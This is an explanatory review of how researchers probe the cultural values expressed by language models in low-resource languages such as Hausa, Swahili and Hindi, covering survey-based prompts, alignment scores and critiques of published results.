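# Probing the cultural values of language models in low-resource languages

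## Asking a language model about values in a language with little text

Large language models learn to continue text by training on a very large collection of it. The leading models probably learn mainly from English, according to *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), though people across the world write to them in their own languages. Questions about family, religion, work or politics have no single correct answer, and people in different countries answer them differently. Researchers ask a model such questions, called value probes, to find out which values its answers express. The results are hardest to interpret in low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on, however many people speak them. A model's numerical answer in Hausa may match the views of Hausa speakers, but it may also be chance, or the answer the model would have given in English.

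### From a survey question to a number

*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the procedure with one statement from the World Values Survey, "It is a duty towards society to have children." In Kenya, the survey's interviewers put it to respondents in Swahili as "Ni wajibu kwa jamii kupata watoto". Kazemi and colleagues gave the same Swahili wording to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

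Some survey questions do not suit a model. Kazemi and colleagues left out questions of fact, as well as questions about happiness or trust in neighbours, because the answers to the latter depend on personal experience. They kept 94 of the survey's 259 core questions. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, applied a similar filter and kept 144.

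The item then needs a wording in the target language. Kazemi and colleagues used the survey's own Swahili questionnaire, so that the model and the Kenyan respondents answered the same question in the same words, and had a native speaker compare it with the English. Where no official translation exists, researchers must produce one. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had the model itself translate their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers checked the translations. Official wordings can also contain errors. The World Values Survey's *Project WVS Questionnaire* (2011), a draft Hausa questionnaire for Nigeria, gives the same Hausa phrase for "tolerance and respect for other people" and "thrift, saving money and things".

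The next step is to write the prompt, the text that the model receives. In the Kenyan example, it contains the Swahili statement, the answer scale with its end points explained, and an instruction to reply with a number as a citizen of Kenya would. Swahili is the prompt language, and the instruction to answer as a Kenyan is a country framing. Kazemi and colleagues used both, but a study can also use either alone, or neither.

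How much researchers can learn from a reply depends on what they record. Kazemi and colleagues took one number per run and averaged three runs. Durmus and colleagues recorded the probability that the model assigned to each permitted option, which gives a distribution of answers from a single question. Many commercial models do not expose these probabilities, so Liu and colleagues asked each model to write a percentage for every option. Some replies give researchers nothing to record, either because the model refuses to answer or because its answer is invalid, meaning that it fits no permitted option (for example, a number outside the scale).

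The last step is to compare the model's answer with people's answers. In an example from Kazemi and colleagues, the Kenyan mean is 8 and the model answers 4. The gap of 4 is half the Kenyan mean, and they count any gap of at least half the human mean as an error. They repeated the procedure for all 94 questions in 21 country-language pairs.

### The human answers

Most value probes borrow their questions from a few large surveys, most often the World Values Survey. It has run seven waves since 1981, and the latest covers 66 countries and territories with more than 1,000 respondents in each, as Liu and colleagues report. Interviewers mostly work face to face, and every national team must translate the questionnaire into each language that at least 15% of the population speaks. The 2018 questionnaire for Nigeria is available in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba (World Values Survey, 2024).

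The World Values Survey is unusually useful for low-resource languages, but its published national figures do not describe individual language communities. Of the 1,237 Nigerian respondents in the data (World Values Survey, 2024), 417 spoke Hausa at home. A researcher who compares a model's Hausa answers with the Nigerian mean is therefore comparing them mostly with the answers of people who speak another language at home. Kazemi and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping respondents by interview language and keeping only groups of at least 175.

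The human figures also change between survey waves, so a model's measured distance from "Nigeria" depends on the wave used. One item asks how important God is in the respondent's life, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very). In the World Values Survey (2021) file for Nigeria in 2012, 63.9% of respondents chose 10 and the mean was 9.03. In the World Values Survey (2024) file for 2018, 86.3% chose 10, and the counts give a mean of 9.46. These are raw counts of respondents, not population estimates, so part of the change may come from who took part.

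Geert Hofstede's *Values Survey Module* is a shorter questionnaire. Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, described national cultures by their scores on a few dimensions, such as individualism, and the 2013 version covers six. Its opening items ask how important various features of an ideal job would be, on a scale from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5. Hofstede's instructions restrict it to comparing matched samples from two or more societies and rule out using it on individuals or a single group. It is hard to see what a matched sample would be for a language model. The translations are another weakness, since researchers supply them and Hofstede's *VSM 2013* page offers them without quality control. The questionnaire is also open to dispute when used on people. In *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, Gerlach and Eriksson (2021) tested three of its scales in 57 countries and found that the country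 scores correlated only weakly with other scores for the same dimensions.

Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic assembled GlobalOpinionQA to test language models. It contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, along with the answers people gave in each country. Of these questions, 2,203 come from the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, and 353 come from the World Values Survey. They caution that these surveys were not designed for language models, so it is uncertain how far a model's answers measure the same things as a person's. Most studies in the field also use countries to represent cultures, which *LLMs and Cultural Values* concedes is a gross simplification, though a workable one for broad comparisons.

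### Two ways to score the match

An alignment score is a number for how close a model's answers are to those of a surveyed population. The simplest kind rests on the distance between means:

distance = | mean of the model's answers − mean of the people's answers |

A smaller distance means a closer match. Dividing the distance by the largest possible gap (9 on a scale from 1 to 10) and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score that rises with agreement.

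The second kind compares whole distributions. Let P be the shares of people who chose each option, Q the shares or probabilities for the model, and M the average of the two, option by option. The Jensen-Shannon distance is

JSD(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) )

with the sums running over the options. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they share no option at all. Durmus and colleagues take 1 − JSD for each question and average it over all questions for which a country has data.

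Comparing means ignores how answers are spread. A population split evenly between 1 and 10 has the same mean as one split evenly between 5 and 6. The Jensen-Shannon distance distinguishes these populations but ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answers 10, a model that always answers 9 scores zero, the same as a model that always answers 1. Liu and colleagues therefore prefer a third measure, the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far along the scale answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They divide this distance by the number of options minus one and subtract the result from 1.

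### What counts as low-resource

The share of the world's websites in a language is a rough guide to how much text a developer can collect in it. Kazemi and colleagues give shares of 49.7% for English, 0.04% for Hindi, 0.0015% for Swahili and 0.0001% for Hausa, using 2024 figures from Web Technology Surveys. They call a language low-resource if its share is below 0.1%, and only 38 of the world's more than 7,000 languages exceed that threshold.

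Ranking languages by number of speakers gives a different order. Hindi has about 350 million native speakers in the same table, nearly as many as English, but still falls below the line. Hausa has 54 million, but Hindi's share of websites is 400 times larger. "Low-resource" therefore covers languages that differ widely in web presence, and a result in Hindi is weak evidence about Hausa. The speaker counts are also uncertain. The table gives Swahili 5.3 million speakers, which leaves out the many people who learned it as a second language.

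*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts languages into six classes instead of drawing a single line between high-resource and low-resource. It counts Wikipedia pages, as a measure of plain text, and entries in two catalogues of labelled datasets, in which people have marked up text for a particular task. Class 0 holds 2,191 languages with virtually no data, 88% of those classified. Class 5 holds seven, among them English, Spanish and Japanese. Swahili and Amharic are in class 2, with a small set of labelled data. Using two measures separates languages that have plenty of both kinds of data from those that have plenty of only one. Vietnamese, with 1.1% of websites, counts as high-resource for Kazemi and colleagues, but Joshi and colleagues put it in class 4 because it has less labelled data than the languages in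 class 5, despite having plenty of plain text.

In *Bhaasha, Bhāṣā, Zaban*, Poria and Huang (2025) define a low-resource language as one that lacks data and standard tests for most language-processing tasks, and they regard Hindi and Bengali as under-resourced in this sense. Yet their inventory lists Hindi datasets for all the main tasks, and many more datasets for Hindi than for most South Asian languages. It is therefore safer to read the label as a position on a scale than as a category. None of these measures shows how much text in a language a given model trained on, or how well the model splits that language into tokens, the units of text it reads and writes.

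### Four possible results

In an invented example, answers to a survey question on a scale from 1 to 10 average 9 among speakers of the local language and 6 in the United States. A researcher asks a model the question in the local language many times, varying the wording slightly and printing the scale sometimes from 1 to 10 and sometimes from 10 to 1.

If the model's answers are aligned with the speakers, they stay near 9 even when the wording changes. Its answers to other items should also rise and fall with local opinion.

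An English-like default is an answer that matches the model's English answers, or those of English-speaking populations, but not the views of the language's speakers. In this case the answers cluster near 6 and are just as stable. To recognize the pattern, the researcher needs the model's English answers to the same item, and the two populations must differ on that item. If the local mean were also 6, aligned answers and English-like defaults would look the same.

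Noise is variation that comes from chance, wording or answer order and not from a stable position. In the extreme case the model picks each number from 1 to 10 equally often, and the mean is

(1 + 2 + … + 10) / 10 = 5.5

The mean of 5.5 is 3.5 points from the local mean and only half a point from the American one. A study that reports only the mean could describe these answers as moderate, since 5.5 is the middle of the scale, or as Western. The standard deviation distinguishes random answers from a stable preference, since it is about 2.9 for uniformly random answers and close to zero for a model that consistently chooses 6.

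Answer order can produce the same mean without any randomness. *LLMs and Cultural Values* cites evidence that models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. A model that always chose the first option would answer 1 on the normal scale and 10 on the reversed one, again averaging 5.5. The researcher has to report the two orders separately to show this effect.

The choice of score matters as much as the spread. The Nigerian answers of 2012 on the importance of God have almost exactly the local mean of the invented item, so they can serve as its human distribution. Scoring four artificial answer patterns against them gives these values:

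| Pattern of model answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance between means | 1 − Jensen-Shannon distance | 1 − normalized Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the people | 9.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always 9 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Always 6 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| Uniformly random | 5.5 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 0.41 | 0.61 |

Measured by the distance between means, random answers score worst, slightly below always answering 6. On the Jensen-Shannon form, they score much better than a model that always gives the local mean, because they put some weight on every option that people chose. Real models rarely behave as uniformly as these artificial ones, but they do sometimes concentrate strongly on one answer. Durmus and colleagues asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, and their model gave the economy a probability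 of 1.35%, while 41.2% of American and 83.08% of Russian respondents chose it. A low Jensen-Shannon score can therefore reflect overconfidence as well as foreign values, and a middling one can reflect noise.

Averaging a few runs does not remove the difficulty. Three random picks from 1 to 10 average 8 or more about 8% of the time, which would look like alignment on a single item where the human mean is 9. Under a more tolerant rule that counts an error only when the gap is at least half the human value, the average of three random picks would be counted as correct on that item about 72% of the time.

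Refusals and invalid answers produce missing data, which a mean can hide. Suppose the researcher sends the invented item 100 times, 60 replies contain no usable number, and the other 40 average 9. A table of means would show perfect agreement with the local population, even though the model mostly failed to answer. Readers can see this only if the study reports how many replies it discarded in each language, and how many of those were refusals or fitted none of the options.

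## Comparing model answers with national surveys

The most direct study design asks a model survey questions in many languages and compares its answers with survey results from the countries where people speak those languages. The earliest comparisons found little agreement in any language. A larger one in 2024 found less agreement for languages with less presence on the web, but its scoring rule and choice of countries leave several possible explanations for this result.

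### Early comparisons

Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, tested three models that predate today's chatbots: mBERT, XLM and XLM-R. Because these models fill gaps in sentences, the researchers turned survey questions into statements with a missing word, for example about whether time for home life is "important" or "unimportant". They then measured how much more probability the model gave to one word than to the other. They chose 13 languages, each spoken mainly in one country or a small region, and required at least 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each so that the models had some text to learn from. The smallest Wikipedia in the set was Tagalog's, with 43,145 articles. The set includes Urdu and Bengali but no African language.

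The models' answers varied by language, but not in line with the surveys. On World Values Survey questions, between 42% and 51% of country pairs differed significantly, depending on the model. For each topic, Arora and colleagues ranked the 13 countries by the model's answers and by people's survey answers. The correlations between the two rankings ranged from −0.38 to 0.50, and none was statistically significant. With only 13 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate match.

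On some topics, the models' answers matched each other much better than they matched people's answers. On security, mBERT and XLM-R ranked the countries similarly (a correlation of 0.83), although neither ranking matched the survey. All three models received the same machine-translated sentences, so the translations' wording may account for part of this agreement. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, used the same 13 languages with a newer model, mT5, and again found a poor match with the survey.

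Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, tested how chatbots respond to requests for advice. They wrote 50 dilemmas for each of five Hofstede dimensions, such as whether to take a medicine that makes the user ill but protects the family, and told the model to pick a side. They gave the dilemmas to five models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both in English with a country framing and translated into the languages of 36 countries. Twelve of these languages, including Hindi, Sinhala and Mongolian, each make up less than 0.1% of internet content.

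The paper's text reports only one significant match. When GPT-4o was prompted in high-resource languages, its share of individualistic advice had a correlation of 0.71 with the countries' individualism scores. The results table marks many weaker correlations as significant, including one of −0.03. A correlation that small can reach the stated significance level only with thousands of data points, so the significance tests probably counted each reply, rather than each country, as an observation. With the 36 countries as observations, a correlation must be at least about 0.33 in size to be significant. By that standard, the individualism correlations across all languages for GPT-4 (0.48) and GPT-4o (0.45) are also significant. Several other correlations of similar size are negative, meaning that the advice tended to go in the opposite direction from the national scores.

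Kharchenko and colleagues also write that models sometimes do better in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. In one of their examples, GPT-4 on uncertainty avoidance (a society's discomfort with unknown situations), the correlation was −0.66 in high-resource languages and −0.53 in low-resource ones. Both values are strongly negative, so GPT-4 did poorly in both groups, though less poorly in low-resource languages.

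Their clearest evidence about low-resource languages concerns long-term orientation, the preference for future rewards over tradition. More than 80% of the advice favoured the long-term option in every language, including English, and under both kinds of prompt. This held even for Sri Lanka, Georgia and Mongolia, whose national scores lean the other way. Random choices between two options would have given about 50%, so the result reflects a stable preference in the models and cannot be explained by noise.

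### Web presence and error in GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o

Kazemi and colleagues asked whether the mismatch is larger for languages with less text. Their 21 country-language pairs draw on 29,590 survey respondents. Eight of the languages fall below their 0.1% threshold: Hindi, Burmese, Swahili, Filipino, Tajik, Amharic, Hausa and Shona. For each pair, they calculated the error rate, the percentage of the 94 questions on which the model's answer counted as an error.

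They then compared the error rates with the logarithm of each language's web presence, so that every tenfold increase in websites counts as one step. English and Hausa lie 5.7 steps apart. A straight line through the 21 points accounts for 44% of the variance in error rates for GPT-4o and 72% for the older GPT-4-turbo. With so few points, both figures are uncertain. The 44% is a share of the differences between language pairs and does not measure how well the model does in any of them, although the paper sometimes describes it as a share of the model's ability to represent values.

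Kazemi and colleagues report an error rate more than five times higher in the languages with the least web presence than in those with the most. They sort countries into three bands, with error rates under 15% in the lowest and 30% to 45% in the highest. Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Tajikistan were among the countries with the widest gaps between model and survey answers.

The model did better in Hindi and Swahili than in the other low-resource languages, which Kazemi and colleagues tentatively attribute to the wide use of English in India and Kenya. If they are right, the model learned about Indian and Kenyan opinion from English text, and the amount of Hindi or Swahili on the web mattered less. But widespread English cannot be a sufficient explanation, because English is also an official language in Nigeria and Zimbabwe, where the model did badly.

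The move from GPT-4-turbo to GPT-4o reduced the error rate in low-resource languages by about 10 percentage points relative to high-resource ones. Part of this relative gain arose because GPT-4o's error rate rose for some high-resource languages, most clearly for English in the United States. Better answers in languages such as Hausa and Amharic therefore only partly explain why GPT-4o's error rate is less strongly linked to a language's web presence.

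Kazemi and colleagues dropped Mandarin Chinese, which may also have affected the fit. In an earlier version of the analysis, Mandarin had a much higher error rate than its web presence would predict. They excluded it partly because the Chinese questionnaire lacked 18 of the questions. They also argue that censorship and spam have distorted the Chinese text available for training. But censorship also affects countries that stayed in the sample, such as Iran and Tajikistan, so this argument does not apply only to China.

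### How the error rule treats low ratings

A model's answer counts as an error if it differs from the human mean by at least half of that mean, so the permitted gap shrinks as the mean falls. On a scale from 1 to 10, suppose that people's answers average 1.6 and the model's answer is 3. The gap of 1.4 is 88% of the mean, so the answer counts as an error. If people's answers average 6.5 and the model's answer is 4, the gap is larger, at 2.5, but it is only 38% of the mean, so the answer does not count as an error.

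Two artificial models show how much the comparison depends on the human mean. One averages three random numbers from 1 to 10, to match the three runs in the study. The other answers 5 to every question.

| Human mean (scale 1 to 10) | Model answers that pass | Error rate of random answers | Always answering 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | below 2.4 | 96.5% | error |
| 3.0 | above 1.5 and below 4.5 | 72.1% | error |
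| 6.5 | above 3.25 and below 9.75 | 8.5% | correct |
| 9.0 | above 4.5 | 28.3% | correct |

A model that always answers 5, whatever the country, makes an error only where the human mean is 3.33 or lower. It can therefore achieve a low error rate on questions with high human means, so a low error rate is weak evidence that a model has learned a population's values.

The direction of the scale also matters. Reversing it turns a mean of 1.6 into 9.4 and an answer of 3 into 8. The opinions and the gap of 1.4 are unchanged, but the gap is now 15% of the mean, so the answer no longer counts as an error.

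This matters most for the ethical questions. Fourteen of the 94 questions ask how justifiable an act is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Most people everywhere would give acts such as stealing, taking bribes and beating one's wife a very low rating, so the rule is strict in rich and poor countries alike. This raises error rates generally but does little to separate the languages. Five other items in the group (abortion, divorce, sex before marriage, suicide and euthanasia) divide countries more sharply. The model has less margin for error in a society that condemns divorce, where the mean is low, than in one that accepts it, where the mean is high.

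The fourteen ethical ratings make up 15% of the questions, so this effect can add at most 15 percentage points to any pair's error rate. If the effect differs between countries only on the five divisive items, it can add about 5 points to the gap between two pairs. That is not enough to produce error rates above 30% in some countries and below 15% in others. It could still explain a good part of the gap within the ethical questions, which Kazemi and colleagues list as one of three topics with clearly higher error in low-resource languages. The other two are security, and political culture and regimes.

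The security questions have a similar problem. For street crime and fear of war, the survey codes "very frequently" and "very much" as 1 and "not at all" as 4. The rule is therefore strict where people are afraid, because the mean is low, and lenient where they feel safe. If the human mean is 1.3, a model's answer of 2 counts as an error, even though it is only one option away from the most common answer. If the mean is 3.7, the same answer passes, even though it is on the opposite side of the scale.

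A model can do badly on some of the survey questions because it knows little about local conditions, which is different from misrepresenting people's values. Kazemi and colleagues set out to exclude questions that depend on personal experience, but seven of the ten security questions ask how often things such as robberies or drug sales happen in the respondent's own neighbourhood. Another ten questions, under political participation, ask about the conduct of elections, such as how often voters are bribed or threatened.

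Short scales that include zero, such as the 0-to-2 scale used for some questions, produce an odder result. If the human mean is 0.3, a model that answers 0 every time has chosen the nearest available number, but its gap is still 0.3. Always answering 0 counts as an error unless every respondent also answers 0.

Kazemi and colleagues call the 50% threshold arbitrary and test others. At 10%, nearly all languages have high error rates, and the relationship with web presence is weaker. The relationship strengthens as the threshold rises to about 60%, then weakens. Changing the percentage does not address the problem because every threshold still measures the gap against the human mean.

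They had first tried an absolute rule, which converted all scales to run from 1 to 10 and counted a gap of three points as an error. They abandoned it because the error rate then depended on the type of scale. On a four-point question, one step becomes exactly three points after conversion, so choosing the neighbouring option is already an error, whereas a ten-point question allows a miss of two steps. When they describe the Chinese result under this rule, they still refer to an error rate that web presence predicts, so some relationship seems to have existed under the absolute rule too, although with a smaller set of questions. Dividing each gap by the length of the scale and averaging the results would have avoided both difficulties, since it needs no threshold.

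### Wealth, censorship and who writes online

Even with a better score, the correlation would not show that scarce text causes the errors. Kazemi and colleagues state that their findings are correlational and that they did not control for income per person or for cultural similarity to wealthy countries. This is a serious gap because the eight low-resource languages in their sample represent India, Myanmar, Kenya, the Philippines, Tajikistan, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, all of them much poorer than Germany, Japan or the United States. If a model gave the typical opinions of rich countries for every country, its errors would grow with a country's cultural distance from rich countries. Web presence would then predict the errors well, because the web is also largest in rich countries, but adding more Hausa text might not reduce them.

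Censorship is another possible explanation. Kazemi and colleagues point out that three of the four countries with the widest gaps score poorly on internet freedom. If people cannot write freely about their government, the text a model learns from differs from what they tell an interviewer in private. This would fit the high error on questions about political systems. It would also apply to languages with plenty of text. Farsi, Russian and Vietnamese, all in the sample, each have more than 1% of the world's websites, but the governments of Iran, Russia and Vietnam restrict what people publish. Comparing these three with equally well-represented languages from freer countries would help to separate the effects of censorship from those of scarcity, but the paper does not do this.

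Even without censorship, the people who write online are also a biased sample of the population. They tend to be younger, better educated and more privileged than the average survey respondent. Arora and colleagues make a similar point about Wikipedia, where a small group of editors writes most of the text in each language. In countries where few people are online, writers probably differ even more from survey respondents. Correcting this bias would require text from other people rather than more text from the same writers.

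Another problem is that the prompt asks the model to answer as a citizen of Nigeria, but the human mean comes only from respondents who took the interview in Hausa. Hausa speakers live mostly in the north and are mostly Muslim, so their views on religion or divorce may differ from the national average. A model that predicted the national average perfectly could therefore still differ from the human mean. This cannot happen where nearly everyone took the interview in one language, as in Japan.

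Liu and colleagues provide evidence for another possibility, that models reproduce something close to a world average. They asked eight models their questions in English without naming a country, and compared the answers with national responses from the survey's latest wave. Models scored higher for countries whose responses were close to the average of all countries. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored highest for the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and lowest for Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). Scores were also high for Mongolia, although Kharchenko and colleagues class Mongolian as low-resource. A model's answers can therefore match a country's because its people hold fairly average opinions, regardless of what text in their language the model was trained on.

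Choosing between these explanations would require asking the model the same questions in English. If GPT-4o, answering as a Nigerian citizen, gave nearly the same answers in English and Hausa, the error would lie in its representation of Nigeria. If the English answers were accurate and the Hausa answers were not, the problem would be the language. Kazemi and colleagues report no such control in the main text or the appendices, and only the American pair used English. Their results show that the error is higher in most of the low-resource pairs, but not whether it comes from an English-like default, noise or poor comprehension of the question.

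### Prompting in the language of the survey

Liu and colleagues did include an English comparison, and their result is more encouraging. They tested whether a model's answers move closer to a country's survey results when the whole prompt is in the language of that country's questionnaire. They used eight models, ten countries and three types of prompt, which gave 240 cases. The first type didn't mention the country, the second included an instruction to answer as a person from the country, and the third added five examples of how people there had answered other questions. Switching from English to the local language raised the alignment score in over 82% of the cases.

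The ten countries cover eight languages: Spanish (in Argentina, Chile and Uruguay), Chinese, Japanese, Korean, German, Russian, Vietnamese and Portuguese. None is low-resource by the 0.1% criterion. Korean has the smallest web presence of the eight, at 0.8% of websites, 8,000 times Hausa's share. The finding therefore does not contradict the results for Hausa or Amharic, and it cannot be extended to those languages without further tests.

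Every improvement also counts equally toward the 82%, however small. Without a country framing, using the local language raised the eight models' average score from 0.812 to 0.837 for China and from 0.841 to 0.861 for Germany, but only from 0.863 to 0.864 for Uruguay. A gain of 0.02 is noticeable but modest compared with the 0.11 gap between DeepSeek-R1's highest and lowest country scores.

The results for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and which had the highest average score of the eight models, show how much of the gain remains once the prompt names the country:

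| Country | English, no country named | Local language, no country named | English, country named | Local language, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.835 | 0.860 | 0.895 | 0.898 |
| Germany | 0.883 | 0.880 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| Japan | 0.874 | 0.895 | 0.888 | 0.912 |
| South Korea | 0.866 | 0.874 | 0.881 | 0.884 |
| Vietnam | 0.811 | 0.841 | 0.834 | 0.854 |
| Brazil | 0.883 | 0.875 | 0.898 | 0.888 |

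Naming the country in English raised the score in all six cases. Adding the local language clearly raised it further in Japan and Vietnam, made almost no difference in China, Germany and South Korea, and lowered it in Brazil. For GPT-5, the prompt language may work partly as a hint about which country is meant, so it helps less when the prompt already names the country. The Spanish results fit this explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that a prompt in Spanish may produce the average opinion of the Spanish-speaking world, since the language does not identify a single country.

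Their tests of smaller models give some reason for caution about prompting in low-resource languages. They ran six sizes of Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, in Chinese and German. Without a country framing, prompting in Chinese lowered the match with Chinese opinion in the two smallest models and raised it in the four larger ones. German prompts improved the match with German opinion in only two of the six, including the largest. A plausible explanation is that prompting in a language helps only if the model knows the language well enough. A large model may handle Hausa or Amharic about as well as a small model handles German, in which case prompting it in those languages could make its answers worse.

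The design would work for some low-resource languages. Liu and colleagues required that a country's survey use a single language and that the models support that language. Nigeria and Ethiopia fail the first condition because each had questionnaires in three languages. Liu and colleagues' list of questionnaires shows that Kenya's survey used only Swahili, Myanmar's only Burmese, Bangladesh's only Bangla and Pakistan's only Urdu. Swahili and Burmese are both below the 0.1% line, and both have official survey wording and human answers available.

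## Experiments that vary the prompt language and the country separately

Kazemi and colleagues changed the prompt language and the country together, so their results cannot separate the effects of the two. A crossed design can separate them by asking the same question in English and in the local language, each time with and without a country framing. The researcher then compares the four sets of answers with one another and with the survey.

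### Four prompts for one question

Take again an invented survey item with a local mean of 9 and an American mean of 6. Four models with different strengths and faults might give these average answers:

| Model | English, no country | Local language, no country | English, country named | Local language, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-like default, knows local opinion | 6.0 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 8.6 |
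| English-like default, does not know local opinion | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Local opinion tied to the local language | 6.0 | 8.7 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Knows local opinion, reads the language badly | 6.0 | 5.5 | 8.7 | 5.6 |

Comparing the two prompts that don't name a country reveals an English-like default. For the model that has learned local opinion, switching from English to the local language moves the answer by 0.1, but it would have to move by 3 to reach the local mean. A study that always named the country would miss this, because the same model answers 8.6 when the country is named. But people who write to a chatbot in their own language rarely start by stating their nationality.

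Prompts that name the country show whether a model could have matched local opinion more closely. Naming the country in an English prompt raises one model's answer from 6.0 to 8.7 but the other's only from 6.0 to 6.3, so only the first model has usable information about local opinion.

The results for the model that reads the local language badly show why all four prompts are necessary. When no country is named, its answers of 6.0 and 5.5 look much like a default. When the country is named, it answers 8.7 in English but 5.6 in the local language, so its difficulty is with the language.

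### Naming the country and changing the language

*LLMs and Cultural Values* comes close to this design. It appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Computational Linguistics* in 2026. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn tested ten models from late 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1. They asked each model 63 questions, made up of the 24 questions in Hofstede's module and 39 from the World Values Survey.

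The study matched 11 countries with one language each: Arabic, Brazilian Portuguese, Chinese, Dutch, English, Farsi, German, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Turkish. Only Hindi falls below the 0.1% threshold, so it provides the study's only evidence on low-resource languages.

The models received each item in four forms. Three were in the local language: the bare question, the question with an instruction to reply as a human, and the question with an instruction to reply as, for example, an Indian person. The fourth put the country instruction in English. Running every prompt 12 times produced 332,640 responses.

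Without the instruction to reply as a human, models switched between answering as people and answering as software. When asked how important leisure is, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", adding that an artificial intelligence needs no leisure time. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn therefore left the bare questions out of their main analysis.

The first test was whether the models' answers to each item rise and fall across countries as people's do. On the World Values Survey items, the correlation averaged 0.23 for the local language alone, 0.38 for the local language with the country named, and 0.44 for English with the country named. On Hofstede's dimensions, the corresponding averages were 0.10, 0.28 and 0.53. Naming the country thus helped much more than changing the language, and when the country was named, prompts in the local language produced a worse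 match than prompts in English.

For each country, they then correlated the models' answers with people's answers across 23 World Values Survey questions. When the prompt named the country, the correlation was about the same in the local language (0.57) as in English (0.55).

The paper treats English without a country only as its American condition. But that prompt is the same whichever country is under study, so the published correlations also supply the missing fourth cell for the other ten countries:

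| Country and language | English, no country | Local language, no country | English, country named | Local language, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Turkey, Turkish | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Egypt, Arabic | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Iran, Farsi | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| China, Chinese | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Russia, Russian | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
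| Brazil, Portuguese | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Japan, Japanese | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Germany, German | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Netherlands, Dutch | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Average of the ten | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

On average, using the local language alone added 0.09 to the correlation, naming the country in English added 0.17, and doing both added 0.19. For India, however, prompting in Hindi helped slightly more than naming the country in English, and doing both helped most. With only 23 questions, correlations of 0.20 and 0.33 are too close to tell apart, so the Hindi result is at most weak evidence that the average pattern does not hold for low-resource languages.

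The bias is much larger than any of these gains. When the models replied in Hindi as an Indian person, their answers correlated at 0.33 with those of Indian respondents and at 0.68 with those of Americans. Telling the models in English to reply as an Arab person produced a closer match to Indian opinion (0.57) than telling them to reply as an Indian person. All ten models, including the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, matched Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States best. Japan is in this group because Japanese answers to these questions resemble those of the other three countries.

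The question about religion has respondents rate how important religion is in their life, from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important). The survey mean is 1.56 in India and 2.30 in the United States. When the prompt named no country, the ten models averaged 2.79 in English and 2.70 in Hindi. When it asked them to answer as an Indian person, they averaged 1.27 in English and 1.76 in Hindi.

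These averages look like an English-like default in models that know Indian opinion because large changes in individual models cancelled out. When the prompt language changed from English to Hindi, Qwen moved from 3.75 to 2.00, towards the Indian mean, while GPT-4o moved from 1.50 to 3.00, away from it. An average over models can therefore suggest a default even when individual models respond strongly and unpredictably to the language.

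On some moral questions, the models' answers varied much less between countries than people's did. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the justifiability of homosexuality, it was 0.59 among people, 0.10 among models when only the prompt language changed, and 0.29 among models when an English prompt named the country. For abortion, the corresponding figures were 0.45, 0.07 and 0.18.

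### Ninety societies and their everyday norms

Newer models also make societies look too similar. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. The survey used 150 scenarios, such as kissing in a public park, made by combining 15 behaviours with 10 situations. People rated how appropriate the behaviour was from −2.5 to +2.5, and the models had to estimate the average rating in a named society. The main prompts were in English.

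For each scenario, Eriksson and colleagues divided the standard deviation of each model's estimates across societies by that of the survey averages. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model's estimates vary as much as the survey averages do. The four models' ratios ranged from 0.43 to 0.49. Some of the variation in the survey is due to chance, since a typical average rests on only 54 ratings. Correcting for this raises the ratios to between 0.47 and 0.54, so the models' estimates showed about half as much variation between societies as there really is.

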